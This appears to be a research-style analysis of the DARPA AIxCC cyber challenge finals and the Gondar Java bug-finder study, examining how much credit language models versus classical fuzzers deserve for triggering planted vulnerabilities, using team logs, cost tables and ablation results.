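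In a daniel.haxx.se post, curl's lead developer reviewed published excerpts of the planted code and called the curl flaws rather straightforward and not very deeply hidden. The three handlers looked nearly identical, yet the fuzzers and all seven teams missed the bugs in two of them. The excerpts were incomplete, which may explain some of the difference, but a null-pointer error is also far easier to recognize in the code than to trigger through a harness, as the competition required.

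The other five are in Java and were missed for different reasons. One pdfbox harness contained six planted flaws, of which four make the program hang and two exhaust its memory. At least one of the six must have been found, since only five Java flaws went undetected, but most attempts on this harness failed for two related reasons. Hangs produce nearly identical crash reports, so deduplication treated different flaws as one. One hang was also easy to trigger and kept recurring, which stopped the fuzzers from reaching the two memory flaws behind it.

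The obvious remedy was to patch the easy hang and keep fuzzing the repaired program. None of the competing systems tried this, though they were built to write patches. Much of the outcome therefore depended on the order in which the bugs appeared, so these five failures are weak evidence about whether a fuzzer or a model is better at finding such bugs.

### Bugs that fuzzers could find and teams missed

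Nearly all the teams ran parallel fuzzers of their own but did not find everything that the reference fuzzers found. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to engineering problems.

Some projects did not follow the usual OSS-Fuzz setup. A challenge in libavif, an image library, used a testing framework that starts its own fuzzer. The pdfbox challenges came with their own copy of Jazzer, the standard fuzzer for Java, which replaced the version that the teams had installed. Either difference could break a system that expected the usual setup. Wireshark's 47 compiled harnesses took up about 1 TB, and some systems ran out of disk space or memory.

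In other cases, a system could discard a working input. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on most Linux computers, crashes the program only the second time the input runs. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that ran an input only once got no crash and discarded it.

The video decoder dav1d had an integer overflow that AddressSanitizer does not detect. Finding it required UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, which checks for operations that the C language leaves undefined. Several teams included this sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly. Some teams also lost several of the shadowsocks-libev overflows because their deduplication was too broad.

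These cases mean that the teams' results understate what their components could do, and that a bug missing from a team's list may be one that both its fuzzer and its model could have found. They aren't evidence that adding a model makes a fuzzer worse, since a fuzzer-only entry would have faced the same broken setups and full disks.

### Do the models deserve credit for the 22?

Zhang and colleagues think models largely explain why the teams' systems found flaws that the reference fuzzers missed. They note that almost every team had invested in models, while only a few had substantially improved their fuzzing without one. Better fuzzing would therefore explain gains only for those few teams, yet six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of the 22 missed flaws. Trail of Bits, Theori and FuzzingBrain relied mostly on basic parallel fuzzing plus models, and all three found several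 of the 22.

FuzzingBrain is the strongest evidence for this argument. It had no private corpus, custom fuzzers or generated dictionaries, and its fuzzers did not share their corpora. The rest of its bug-finding system consisted almost entirely of models. It still found at least seven of the 22 bugs, most of which are hard to explain without the models. Some of the seven may be joint findings, however, because the system passed its models' failed attempts to the fuzzers for further mutation.

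42-b3yond-6ug fits the argument less well, because it also found at least seven of the 22 but had no agent that looked for bugs. It must be one of the six systems that found that many, since Lacrosse, the seventh, produced inputs for only one planted flaw before it failed. 42-b3yond-6ug's models only supplied seeds. The seeds may have made the difference, but the team had also added a private corpus, dictionaries, another fuzzing engine and directed fuzzing, any of which could account for some of its finds.

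So a system organized around fuzzing found at least seven of the 22 bugs. For these, the model at most prepared work for the fuzzer, and it may not have been needed at all. *FuzzingBrain V2*, for example, describes a later system in which a background fuzzer used model-written seeds to trigger the X-Powered-By bug in about two minutes.

The argument is weakest for any flaws that only Team Atlanta or Shellphish found. Both teams had altered the Java sanitizers to give their fuzzers better guidance, and 14 of the 22 flaws were in Java. Team Atlanta had also written its own concolic engine for Java. Such engines are designed to solve mathematical conditions, so a tool without a model may be able to find a flaw behind a mathematical guard even when an ordinary fuzzer can't.

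Zhang and colleagues say they ran no ablation. The 22 flaws therefore reflect the combined effect of everything the teams added to plain fuzzing, including models, corpora, new fuzzing machinery and more computing time. *OSS-CRS*, which has several of the same authors, similarly says that the competition scored whole systems and gave no way to attribute the results to individual techniques.

In an earlier version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the systems found the 22 flaws "thanks to LLM-driven code understanding." In the final version, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, they wrote that models complement fuzzing in delta scans and where inputs must meet many constraints. The later, more cautious claim fits the evidence better because it doesn't credit all 22 flaws to one component.

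#### Was the comparison fair to the fuzzers?

A fuzzer-only entry in the final would probably have found fewer than 34 flaws on the same machines, because the reference run had some advantages over a competing system. It used only harnesses that led to a planted flaw, whereas a competing system did not know which of the 301 harnesses those were. If a system had spread 16 cores evenly over Wireshark's 47 harnesses, each harness would have received about a third of a core. The reference fuzzers also avoided the crashes and full disks that stopped several teams partway through the competition.

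In other ways the test was too strict. The teams had twelve hours for a full scan, twice as long as a reference run, and could use far more than 16 cores. They could also start from private corpora. A fuzzer might therefore have found some of the 22 flaws with more time or better seeds. If the fuzzers need 18 hours on average to trigger a flaw and are equally likely to succeed at any moment, three six-hour runs would all miss it 37% of the time.

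More fuzzing time could be enough to find a flaw that needs a lucky combination of ordinary mutations, but it would do almost nothing for a flaw behind compression or a precise encoded string, unless a seed or dictionary already supplied the difficult part. Zhang and colleagues name 15 of the 22 flaws as examples, and most of those have an obstacle like compression or an encoded string. This is a good reason to expect that a longer run would still miss many of the 22, but it comes from reading the bugs, and nobody has confirmed it by running the fuzzers longer.

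Other researchers can now attempt the missing experiments, because AIxCC's archive offers the finalists' systems and the challenges for reuse. OpenSSF (2026) also describes CRSBench, a benchmark that combines AIxCC problems with Team Atlanta's internal tests. The competition results are harder to check. Zhang and colleagues have put their scripts and extended analysis online, but when the final paper appeared, DARPA had not yet released the competition data or the framework they used to analyze it.

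## What do the finalists' own records show about which component found each bug?

The finalists' own accounts differ. Team Atlanta, using its logs, attributes at least 58% of the inputs that passed verification to classical components, while FuzzingBrain reports that its models found nearly all of its bugs. Both may be right, because each account describes which component crashed the program first, and the two teams built very different systems. None of the published records shows what a system would have found with one component switched off.

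### Team Atlanta's logs

Team Atlanta, the winner, appears to be the only finalist that published a count by component. Its system had one bug-finding module for C, one for Java, and a third, called Multilang, that worked on both languages. Kim and colleagues used telemetry from the organizers to trace each PoV back to a module:

| Module | PoVs generated | Passed | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
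| Multilang, on C | 217 | 76 | 1 |
| C module | 185 | 18 | 68 |
| Multilang, on Java | 176 | 8 | 9 |
| Java module | 424 | 15 | 73 |
| Unknown | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1,003 | 118 | 151 |

An input passed if it crashed the harness with a stack trace that the system had not seen before. Multilang produced 84 of the 118 passing inputs, or 71%. This doesn't show whether models or fuzzers were responsible, because every module contains both. The C module runs several fuzzers and gives them seeds and mutations from models. The Java module, the basis for a later bug finder called Gondar, combines fuzzers and a concolic engine with a model that writes inputs aimed at dangerous calls.

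For Multilang, the logs go one level deeper and show which of its input generators produced each PoV:

| Source of the input | Model use during the run | PoVs generated | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting corpus | None | 9 | 9 |
| Plain fuzzer | None | 280 | 58 |
| Hybrid (concolic) fuzzer | None | 4 | 2 |
| Dictionary mutation | Low | 6 | 0 |
| Testlang | Medium | 32 | 8 |
| MLLA | High | 39 | 7 |
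| Other modules' PoVs, reported by mistake | Unclear | 23 | 0 |

Of Multilang's 84 passing inputs, 69 (82%) came from sources that used no model during the run, and 15 (18%) came from model-based generators. Nine of the 69 required no search because they were files in the starting corpus that crashed the program as soon as the harness ran them.

In Testlang, a model infers the harness's input format and writes it in a special description language, and ordinary code then generates and mutates inputs from that description. For Testlang's eight PoVs, the model's role was closer to preparing work for a fuzzer than to finding a bug. MLLA is a group of model-based agents that trace calls through the code, name suspected bugs, and write inputs or scripts to trigger them. Its seven PoVs are the clearest cases in Multilang of a model directing the search.

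Models also contributed to a classical component. Team Atlanta's hybrid fuzzer ran without a model, but the team had used models before the competition to describe 13 library functions to it.

Nobody can divide the other 34 passing inputs this way, because 33 came from the C and Java modules and one has no known source. The models' share of the 118 is therefore between 13%, if they produced none of the 34, and 42%, if they produced all of them.

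#### Counting harnesses instead of inputs

These percentages count inputs, and several inputs can trigger the same bug. Team Atlanta's 118 passing PoVs correspond to 43 vulnerabilities in the official results. The two harnesses for libexif, a library that reads photo metadata, produced 25 of the 118, although the organizers planted only two flaws in that library. The extra inputs probably inflate the fuzzers' share.

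Counting harnesses reduces the problem. Kim and colleagues list which components succeeded on each of the 48 harnesses with at least one passing input, and these fall into four groups:

| What succeeded on the harness | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Multilang's classical sources | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| Only Multilang's model-based generators | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Only the C module or the Java module | 2 | 7 | 9 |
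| More than one of these | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| All | 35 | 13 | 48 |

The classical components still found far more bugs in C than the models did. The logs show very little about which component found the Java bugs, because the Java module succeeded on ten of the 13 harnesses and nobody has published a breakdown of what happened inside it.

Multilang's model-based generators succeeded on ten harnesses, and a classical source also succeeded on six of them. The other four are the best candidates for bugs that needed a model, but even these are uncertain. For example, one is a Wireshark harness for Wi-Fi packets, and the plain fuzzer crashed two similar harnesses. Kim and colleagues note that some flaws can be reached through several harnesses, so the fuzzer may have found the same bug through one of those two.

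The logs don't show whether a model or a fuzzer found the X-Powered-By overflow in curl. They contain one passing input for its harness, curl_fuzzer_http, presumably for that flaw, and the C module produced it. A model in that module may have written a seed containing the header's name, or a fuzzer may have got the name from somewhere else.

The duplicates are a rough sign of overlap between modules, since each is a real crash that came too late to earn credit. But at least 65 of the C module's 68 duplicates came from a single harness, so they may represent only a few bugs.

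#### Did the plain fuzzer need the models?

Kim and colleagues warn that their counts cover only the final step in finding each bug. They report that in the practice rounds and their own tests, each generator extended coverage, which helped other components, including the plain fuzzer, find bugs later. They give no figures for this effect.

Models could have helped the plain fuzzer in two ways. Multilang's generators shared a corpus, so the plain fuzzer could start from a file that a model had written. Models also influenced which files the system chose to mutate. For each suspected bug, MLLA listed the lines a run had to pass through. Multilang made half of its choices by a score that favored files covering more of those lines, a quarter at random from files that touched at least one of them, and the last quarter from the whole corpus.

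Zhang and colleagues ran the same plain fuzzer from Multilang without the rest of the system, and it triggered 30 of the 40 planted C flaws. So most of the C bugs credited to it in the final probably didn't depend on the models, although a model's seed may have helped it find some of them sooner. The evidence is weaker for Java, where the fuzzer alone triggered only four of 23 planted flaws.

### 42-b3yond-6ug and Team Atlanta

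42-b3yond-6ug found 41 vulnerabilities and spent $1,100 on models, while Team Atlanta found 43 and spent $29,400. In the figures below for all seven teams, the vulnerability and token counts are from Kim and colleagues, and the points and spending are from Zhang and colleagues. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

| Team | Vulnerabilities found | Points for C PoVs | Points for Java PoVs | Model spending | Compute spending | Model output (millions of tokens) |
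|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 52.6 | 27.0 | $29,400 | $73,900 | 642 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 49.1 | 21.1 | $1,100 | $38,700 | 74 |
| Theori | 34 | 22.7 | 31.6 | $11,500 | $20,300 | 113 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 31.0 | 21.3 | $21,100 | $18,500 | 402 |
| FuzzingBrain | 28 | 22.6 | 29.7 | $12,200 | $63,200 | 85 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 31.4 | 16.5 | $2,900 | $54,900 | 205 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | $600 | $7,100 | 10 |

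Kim and colleagues report each team's finds as a share of 70 planted flaws, but the counts seem to include real flaws that nobody planted. FuzzingBrain reports that six of its 28 finds were previously unknown. Team Atlanta therefore probably found fewer than 43 of the planted flaws, and 42-b3yond-6ug fewer than 41.

In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas (2025), a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, described the team's system about twelve hours before the results came out. The team ran three kinds of fuzzer on a large scale, while an agent read the harness and the code and wrote Python scripts that generated seeds. The team had also collected inputs that triggered old public vulnerabilities and sorted them by file type. For projects new to the system, a small agent chose which type to use. The system otherwise used models only for patching and for judging reports from static analyzers.

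No model in this system could submit a PoV, so first-finder credit goes to the fuzzers for all 41 bugs. This would be true even if the fuzzers had found every bug by starting from a model's seed.

Still, the result is good evidence that a system could come close to the top total without an agent that looked for bugs. The team, 42-b3yond-6ug, had doubted that a system led by models would be effective. After hearing the other finalists describe their systems, lkmidas wrote that the team had been "proven very wrong," with Theori and FuzzingBrain in mind. 42-b3yond-6ug then found more bugs than either of them.

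#### What the spending comparison leaves out

Team Atlanta spent 27 times as much on models as 42-b3yond-6ug, but that gap exaggerates the difference in how much the two teams used them. Team Atlanta's models produced about nine times as much output. 42-b3yond-6ug's models produced nearly as much as FuzzingBrain's for less than a tenth of the money. Spending doesn't track output closely because prices vary widely between models and input costs money too.

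A component can also contribute a lot while spending little money. For example, a script that writes a valid HTTP reply with the right header costs very little, but it could determine whether the system finds the curl bug.

Much of the money also went to work other than finding bugs. Team Atlanta planned to spend a quarter of its model budget on patches, for which it earned 171 points. 42-b3yond-6ug earned only 14 points for patches, mostly because of a bug in how it submitted them. Comparing model bills with the number of vulnerabilities found includes Team Atlanta's spending on patches but not the points it earned for them.

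42-b3yond-6ug kept up with Team Atlanta while spending about half as much on computing, so more computing can't explain that result. It may help explain 42-b3yond-6ug's lead over Theori and Trail of Bits, which each spent about half as much as 42-b3yond-6ug.

But outages probably explain more of that lead. Trail of Bits and Theori stopped making much progress after the third and fourth of the competition's seven phases. The C projects with many easy flaws (Wireshark, shadowsocks-libev and systemd) appeared in phases three to seven, so a system that kept running could collect bugs there that any working fuzzer would find. After 42-b3yond-6ug's system failed completely on one or two of the semifinal's challenges, the team's adviser had put testing and stability ahead of new ideas.

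Team Atlanta's system failed silently on the Java challenges in Apache POI, which contained seven of the 23 planted Java flaws. Without that failure, the team's lead over 42-b3yond-6ug might have been larger.

The three teams that found 28 vulnerabilities each also show why spending should be interpreted cautiously. Trail of Bits spent $21,100 on models and $18,500 on computing, while Shellphish spent $2,900 on models and $54,900 on computing. Their equal totals may be a coincidence, because Trail of Bits lost much of the competition to its outage and Shellphish set its model budget incorrectly, so they are only weak evidence that spending on models and spending on computing can replace each other.

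#### The split between C and Java

The points by language are more informative about the components than the totals are. Theori and FuzzingBrain, which relied most on models, earned the most points for Java PoVs. They also earned the fewest for C, excluding Lacrosse, which failed early. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug, which found the most bugs overall, led in C. This pattern is consistent with the fuzzing-only run, which suggests that fuzzers were enough to find most of the C flaws but few of the Java ones.

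Some of the pattern has other causes. Theori missed many easy C flaws because of its outage, and the POI failure hurt Team Atlanta's results in Java. Theori's lead in Java is still impressive, because its system had largely stopped scoring before the end.

### The teams that credit their models

FuzzingBrain makes the strongest claim for models. In a post on its results, the team (All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain, 2025) reports that model strategies "discovered nearly all POVs" and contrasts them with traditional fuzzing. It does not give a count or explain how it assigned the credit.

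The claim is plausible for this system. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes ten model-based strategies for producing PoVs, which ran in parallel next to an ordinary libFuzzer and saved their failed inputs in its corpus folder. The system deleted any file older than ten minutes to stop the folder from growing too large.

That rule may have weakened the fuzzer, which builds on inputs it found earlier. The scores also suggest that fuzzing contributed little. A PoV earned at most two points, so FuzzingBrain needed at least 12 finds to score its 22.6 points in C and at least 15 to score its 29.7 in Java. It had 28 finds in total, so it must have found 12 or 13 bugs in C, far fewer than the 30 in the fuzzing-only run. FuzzingBrain's fuzzers therefore missed many bugs that a well-run fuzzer could find, which would raise the models' share of the finds even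 if the models were no better than another team's.

Speed further increases the model's share of the credit. FuzzingBrain found most of its vulnerabilities within 30 minutes of starting on a challenge, and according to *Our Key Achievements* in All You Need Is Fuzzing Brain, it was first to prove a Java flaw more often than any other team. If a model triggers a bug in ten minutes, it gets the credit even if a fuzzer would have found the same bug in three hours.

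Several of FuzzingBrain's finds must have been bugs that a fuzzer could also have found. Of its 28 finds, 22 were planted flaws. The six stronger teams, including FuzzingBrain, each found between 7 and 16 planted flaws that fuzzers alone had missed, so a fuzzer could also have found between 6 and 15 of FuzzingBrain's 22. If its models found nearly everything, they found most of these too.

Even if models found nearly all of FuzzingBrain's bugs, as its team claims, fuzzers might have been able to find a good part of them too. The other 7 to 16 bugs are much better evidence for the models, and that evidence doesn't depend on the team's account of its own logs.

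#### Theori's model-based code analysis

Theori (2025) makes the narrower claim that, by having models read the source code, its system RoboDuck found several bugs that traditional techniques missed. The team did not publish how many bugs this was or make clear whether RoboDuck found them in the final or in earlier tests.

"Found" here means that a model pointed to the flaw in the code. For full scans, RoboDuck prompted a model to identify bugs in either a single function or a large group of related files. Other models then filtered the reports. A first check cost about a tenth of a cent per report, and an agent examined at most the top fifth for about 50 cents each. Another agent tried to write a PoV for each remaining report.

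The static analyzer Infer is the traditional technique closest to this. In Theori's system, about 99.9% of Infer's reports were false alarms, and the team did not use it for Java. A model could easily find bugs that this setup missed. The comparison with fuzzers is less clear because Theori kept its fuzzing simple and treated it as a backup.

Theori's post also describes credit going the other way. The team sometimes saw a fuzzer take an input from an agent's unfinished attempt and crash the program before the agent did, so the fuzzer would get the credit in a log of crashes.

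RoboDuck's records also lack evidence about overlap between models. It ran the same PoV task on three models in parallel and saved money by stopping the other two as soon as one succeeded, so we don't know whether they would have succeeded too.

Teams' accounts of their rivals' systems are not always reliable, either. Theori wrote that no other team had used models to write PoVs directly, but Zhang and colleagues found agents that did this in five of the seven systems, including Theori's.

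### Trail of Bits, Shellphish and Lacrosse

The other three finalists have published less about which component found each bug. Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), the slides for a talk given the day after the results, describes a component that wrote seeds to help the fuzzers and also searched for bugs independently and produced PoVs. The second task was more expensive. The output of both tasks went into the fuzzers' corpus, and the slides give a total of 28 vulnerabilities without breaking it down by source.

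A cost comparison by Trail of Bits (2025) shows that the company was the only finalist to spend more on models than on computing. Its models therefore probably contributed a lot, but the spending doesn't prove this, because an outage also cut its fuzzing short.

Shellphish had the widest range of techniques, with 53 components. Besides Grammar Guy, it used models to mark internal values in the source code for a fuzzer to watch, so that the fuzzer gets feedback about more than which lines ran. No other finalist tried this. Shellphish's post-mortem, as Zhang and colleagues summarize it, is mostly about what went wrong, including the incorrect model budget. Shellphish's 28 finds are therefore weak evidence of what these ideas could do in a system that worked as planned.

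Lacrosse's system failed more completely. According to the team's post-mortem, the computer that assigned work to the rest of the system ran out of memory and never recovered. By then, the system had produced more than 1,200 PoVs, all for the same planted vulnerability. Judged by the number of PoVs, Lacrosse would look far more productive than Team Atlanta.

### Why the telemetry cannot settle the question

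The organizers required every team to send logs, including model requests and replies, mainly to monitor and score the competition as it happened. Zhang and colleagues had access to this data but could not establish why some systems failed. Their best guess for Trail of Bits and Theori is that Wireshark's compiled harnesses filled the disks. If the telemetry can't show why a whole system stopped, it is unlikely to show which seed led to a particular crash.

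Unstable servers cut off part of Team Atlanta's logs, so one PoV has no known source, and Kim and colleagues can count only the operations that the logs recorded. The teams also chose what to upload. A missing entry could mean that a component found nothing, that it crashed, or that its team did not send the record.

A record can also credit the wrong component, as happened with Team Atlanta's shared folder. The C and Java modules were supposed to put only seeds there, but they mistakenly added finished PoVs. Multilang picked up 23 of these and reported them as its own. None was counted as a new find, so the main totals did not change. Kim and colleagues could identify the error because the logs listed this folder separately from Multilang's other sources.

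Better logs would fix some of these problems. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future competitions record intermediate results and the systems' decisions, which would help researchers trace a crash back to its seed. The organizers could also enter simple systems of their own for comparison. DARPA planned to release the existing telemetry in October 2025, according to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, but Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper lists the competition data as still awaiting official release.

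Even a complete log can't replace rerunning the system without the model, but such reruns are becoming easier to set up. OpenSSF now lists several finalists' components as separate tools, including Shellphish's fuzzers and grammar generator and Lacrosse's seed generator, so a researcher could run the same fuzzer with and without the model's help.

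## What happens when the agents or the fuzzer are removed from a Java bug finder?

In a controlled test on Java software, a hybrid system lost about four times as many bugs without its language model as without its fuzzer. The system, Gondar, grew out of the Java module that Team Atlanta entered in AIxCC. With GPT-5 as its model, it triggered 37 of 54 known vulnerabilities. Its fuzzer alone triggered 8. Its agents alone would have triggered about 30, though that figure is an estimate, not a rerun result.

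### How Gondar searches

Many Java vulnerabilities arise when an attacker's data reaches a risky call, such as one that runs a system command, opens a file or rebuilds stored objects. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) refers to these calls as sinks. Its bug finder, Gondar, treats reaching a sink and then making the call do something harmful as two separate problems.

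Gondar starts with the static analyzer CodeQL, which normally reports a risky call only if it can trace outside data to that call. Gondar drops this condition and takes every call that matches CodeQL's definitions of risky calls, which gave 8,262 candidates on the benchmark. Simple rules then remove calls in test code and calls whose arguments never change. A call graph, which maps which functions can call which others, is used to remove calls that the harness can't reach. These classical filters eliminated 7,301 candidates. A model then reads the code around the remaining candidates and discards those for which it finds a concrete reason that they are harmless. With GPT-5, 383 calls remained, including 52 of the 54 vulnerable ones.

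One agent, the reaching agent, now picks a route from the harness to each call. It reads the functions along the route and writes a Python script that produces an input. A debugger runs the program on that input with a breakpoint at the call. If the program doesn't reach the call, the agent finds out how far along the route the program got and tries again.

A triggering agent takes over once an input reaches a call. It receives that input, the stack trace, the type of flaw and the conditions under which Jazzer, the standard Java fuzzer, would report an error. It writes a script, runs it, reads the log and revises the script. Jazzer then spends five minutes mutating the agent's attempts. These inputs already reach the call, so at this stage Jazzer ignores coverage and uses only feedback on how close two compared values are to matching.

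Jazzer also runs on its own the whole time. Inputs from both agents, including failed ones, go into its corpus, and any input Jazzer finds that reaches a listed call goes to the triggering agent.

A back door that the AIxCC organizers planted in Jenkins, a server for automating software builds, shows why the two problems need different tools. The program runs an attacker's command if a web request contains a certain header and the hash of the header's value matches the hash of a secret phrase. Similar phrases have completely different hashes, so a fuzzer gets no feedback that a guess is close. But the phrase is written out in the source code, so a model only has to copy it. To trigger the sanitizer, the command must also begin with a particular marker, which the fuzzer Jazzer can find using its comparison feedback.

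### The 54 vulnerabilities

Five security researchers spent 15 person-weeks building the benchmark. It has 54 vulnerabilities of 12 types, spread across 22 open-source projects and 53 harnesses. Of these, 19 come from CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, and 20 come from AIxCC material that predates the final. The researchers injected the other 15, following patterns from real bugs. Two projects contain 24 of the 54 vulnerabilities: Jenkins, with 14, and Apache Tika, a library that extracts text from files, with 10.

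All 54 bugs in the benchmark involve a risky call of the kind Gondar looks for, and CodeQL's list included all of those calls. Many of the planted Java flaws in the AIxCC final wasted time or memory, but the benchmark has only a few such cases, all involving slow regular expressions. The benchmark's results therefore apply to bugs at risky calls and may not carry over to Java bugs in general.

### Does Jazzer need more computing power?

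In the standard test, each harness got three processor cores for 12 hours. Jazzer triggered 8 of the 54 vulnerabilities (15%), close to the 17% of Java flaws that fuzzers alone found in the AIxCC reference run. Fleischer and colleagues then gave it 50 cores for 24 hours:

| Configuration | Reached | Triggered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours | 26 | 8 | $98 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | 29 | 8 | $3,264 |
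| Directed Jazzer | 27 | 12 | $98 |
| Simple agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | – | 12 | $99 |
| Simple agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 15 or 16 | $117 |
| Gondar, GPT-5 | 42 | 37 | $2,429 |
| Gondar, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46 | 41 | $3,051 |

The larger run used 33 times as much processor time and cost more than Gondar did with any model, but it triggered no additional bugs. This was a stricter test of removing the model, because it spent the model's budget on computing instead.

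Jazzer seems to have run out of new code to explore. Half of the targets reached 95% of their final coverage within 15 minutes, and 70% did so within six hours. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs*, a post about the experiment, concludes that Jazzer lacks an understanding of what the code expects, which more resources can't supply. This explanation fits the bugs Jazzer missed in the larger run. It reached 21 vulnerable calls without triggering the flaw, and for 18 of them the input had to satisfy complicated conditions, such as getting a file path past the program's checks.

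The 8 is still not the limit of what classical tools can do in Java, because Directed Jazzer triggered 12 for the same $98.

Team Atlanta's competition system also had stronger classical parts than the baselines. The team's *Atlantis-Java* lists a concolic executor and a second version of Jazzer with more varied mutations, neither of which was among the baselines. Jazzer was a reasonable starting point because, according to the team's *Jazzer+LibAFL*, DARPA had chosen it as the baseline for Java.

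Jazzer may also have found fewer bugs because of its seeds. It started from OSS-Fuzz's corpus where one existed and had no seeds elsewhere. It presumably had none for the 19 CVE bugs, because the researchers wrote new harnesses for those. Of the 35 bugs that Gondar triggered and Jazzer missed, 27 required a strict file format. Twelve needed archives, six needed XML and nine needed more specialized formats, such as Java class files. Ordinary ZIP and XML files would have been easy to add to Jazzer's seeds.

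The simple agent works without Gondar's division of labor, and the researchers told it where each flaw was. It triggered 12 bugs with the weaker Gemini model and 15 or 16 with the stronger one (the paper gives both figures for the stronger model). Fleischer and colleagues conclude that Gondar's results come more from its design than from the model's ability.

Spending complicates that comparison, because the simple agent used $19 of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gondar used $2,954. But Gondar triggered 29 bugs with only $50 of a cheaper model, GPT-OSS-120b, so its design probably matters. It is less clear whether the simple agent worked without a fuzzer. The paper describes it as relying on the model alone, but the cost table includes the usual $98 of fuzzing for it.

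### Removing one agent at a time

Both agent ablations used GPT-5. Without the reaching agent, the number of vulnerabilities reached fell from 42 to 29, only three more than Jazzer reached alone. Without the triggering agent, the number triggered fell from 37 to 18.

Without the triggering agent, the system is close to a fuzzer with model-written seeds, so removing that agent helps show how much of the model's contribution comes from preparing inputs for the fuzzer. Jazzer triggered 8 bugs alone and 18 with the reaching agent's inputs. Adding the triggering agent brought the total to 37. When the components are added in this order, the prepared inputs account for 10 of the 29 extra bugs and the triggering agent for 19. A small part of the 19 belongs to Jazzer, because removing the triggering agent also removes the five-minute fuzzing stage, which triggered two bugs that the agent never triggered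 itself.

This result also makes it less likely that better seeds would have closed the gap. Jazzer triggered fewer than half of the bugs that the full system did, even with the reaching agent's inputs, which were tailored to the vulnerable calls and so should have been more useful than ordinary files.

The full system triggered eight path traversal flaws, which let an attacker read or write files outside the intended folder. Without the triggering agent, it triggered only two. Many of these flaws need a valid ZIP or Java class file, and Jazzer's mutations often broke the file so badly that the program no longer reached the vulnerable call. Without the reaching agent, the system reached five path traversal flaws instead of ten and triggered all five. The flaws it failed to reach were largely the same ones that Jazzer couldn't trigger without the triggering agent. They needed both agents,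 so they count as losses in both ablations.

### Removing the fuzzer

Fleischer and colleagues took their agents-only result from the triggering agent's output in the full GPT-5 run, rather than rerunning Gondar without Jazzer. The agent itself triggered 30 of the 37 bugs in that run. By this estimate, the system loses about seven bugs (19%) without the fuzzer and 29 (78%) without the agents.

The true loss without the fuzzer is probably larger, because some of the triggering agent's starting inputs came from Jazzer. In Batik, a library for SVG images, the call graph contained no route to the vulnerable call, so the reaching agent wrote no inputs. The triggering agent still received 71, which must have come from Jazzer. It failed to trigger the bug, but the five-minute fuzzing stage that followed succeeded. In jackson-databind, which converts data to and from Java objects, none of the reaching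 agent's 49 inputs reached the vulnerable call. The triggering agent triggered the bug anyway, probably from an input that Jazzer had found, yet the agents-only estimate counts the bug as one the agents found by themselves.

#### The seven joint findings

Seven bugs turned up only when the agents and the fuzzer worked together. Team Atlanta gives an example from Apache ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. The program unpacks an archive without properly checking where the files will go. The agent recognized this type of flaw and wrote valid archives that came close to triggering it, which random changes would hardly ever produce. The fuzzer, Jazzer, then quickly made small changes to them until one triggered the sanitizer.

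The seven may not all come from the GPT-5 run, since the comparison refers to Gondar's full configurations in the plural. If they do, they account for the whole difference between the 37 bugs the full system triggered and the agent's 30, so Jazzer alone must have triggered none of those seven. If the count pools several models, some of the seven may be bugs that another model's agent found without help.

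A few could also be due to chance, since the paper does not mention repeated runs. The general pattern is better supported than the exact number. With the three strongest models, the five-minute fuzzing stage succeeded in 17% to 43% of the cases where the triggering agent had failed.

The fuzzer is cheap to keep for someone who already runs Gondar. It accounts for $98 of the $2,429 bill with GPT-5, or about $14 for each of the seven bugs, compared with an average of $66 per bug for the whole system.

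### Cheaper and stronger models

Gondar triggered at least three times as many bugs as Jazzer with every model tested:

| Model in Gondar | Triggered | Total cost | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | $3,051 | $74 |
| GPT-5 | 37 | $2,429 | $66 |
| GLM-5 | 35 | $392 | $11 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 29 | $148 | $5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 | $7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26 | $208 | $8 |

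Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $2,919 and performed about as well as the other two expensive models. It triggered all but two of the bugs it reached, including one that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed.

The open-weight model GLM-5 came within two bugs of GPT-5 for about a sixth of the cost, but it needed more attempts. Of 88 routes to risky calls, it solved 32 with its first input and 44 in the end. The three expensive models solved 42 to 48 with their first input and at most five more with later ones. Triggering a flaw was harder for every model, and no more than 38% of attempts succeeded with the first input.

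Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 35 of the 88 routes, and Fleischer and colleagues attribute 28 of those failures to the static analysis that was supposed to show the model the relevant code. In 20 cases, the agent could not follow the route because the program made an indirect call, which determines the function to run only during execution. Better static analysis might raise the model's score.

Every version of Gondar failed on the same eleven bugs. Four needed unusual changes to a common file format, and three needed both a complicated input and several interactions in the right order. The other four needed either one format inside another, such as an image embedded in a web page, or elaborate stored Java objects. The three expensive models all date from 2025, so newer ones may do better on these bugs.

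### Weak points in the test

Gondar's most important advantage over Jazzer may be a hint about what to look for. Gondar takes a weakness type as input, and the benchmark lists the expected types for each project. The number of candidates suggests that Gondar searched only for those. In GeoNetwork, a catalogue for map data with more than a million lines of code, the search returned only the vulnerable call. The GPT-5 reaching agent wrote three inputs for that call, but none reached it. Someone looking for unknown bugs would have to search for all 12 types and pay to check many more false leads. Even with the hint, 331 of the 383 calls that GPT-5 kept were harmless. These cost money but did not produce false reports, because a finding counted only if it triggered a sanitizer.

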